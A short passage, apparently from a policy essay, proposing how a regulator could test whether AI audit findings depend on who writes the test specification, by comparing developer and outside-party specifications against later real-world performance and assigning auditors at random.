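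A regulator could measure whether auditors' findings depend on who specifies the test. The same auditors would test each system under two specifications, one from the developer and one from a hospital or other outside party, and the regulator would compare both results with the system's performance on a random sample of later use. Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would keep the developer's choice of auditor from affecting the comparison.
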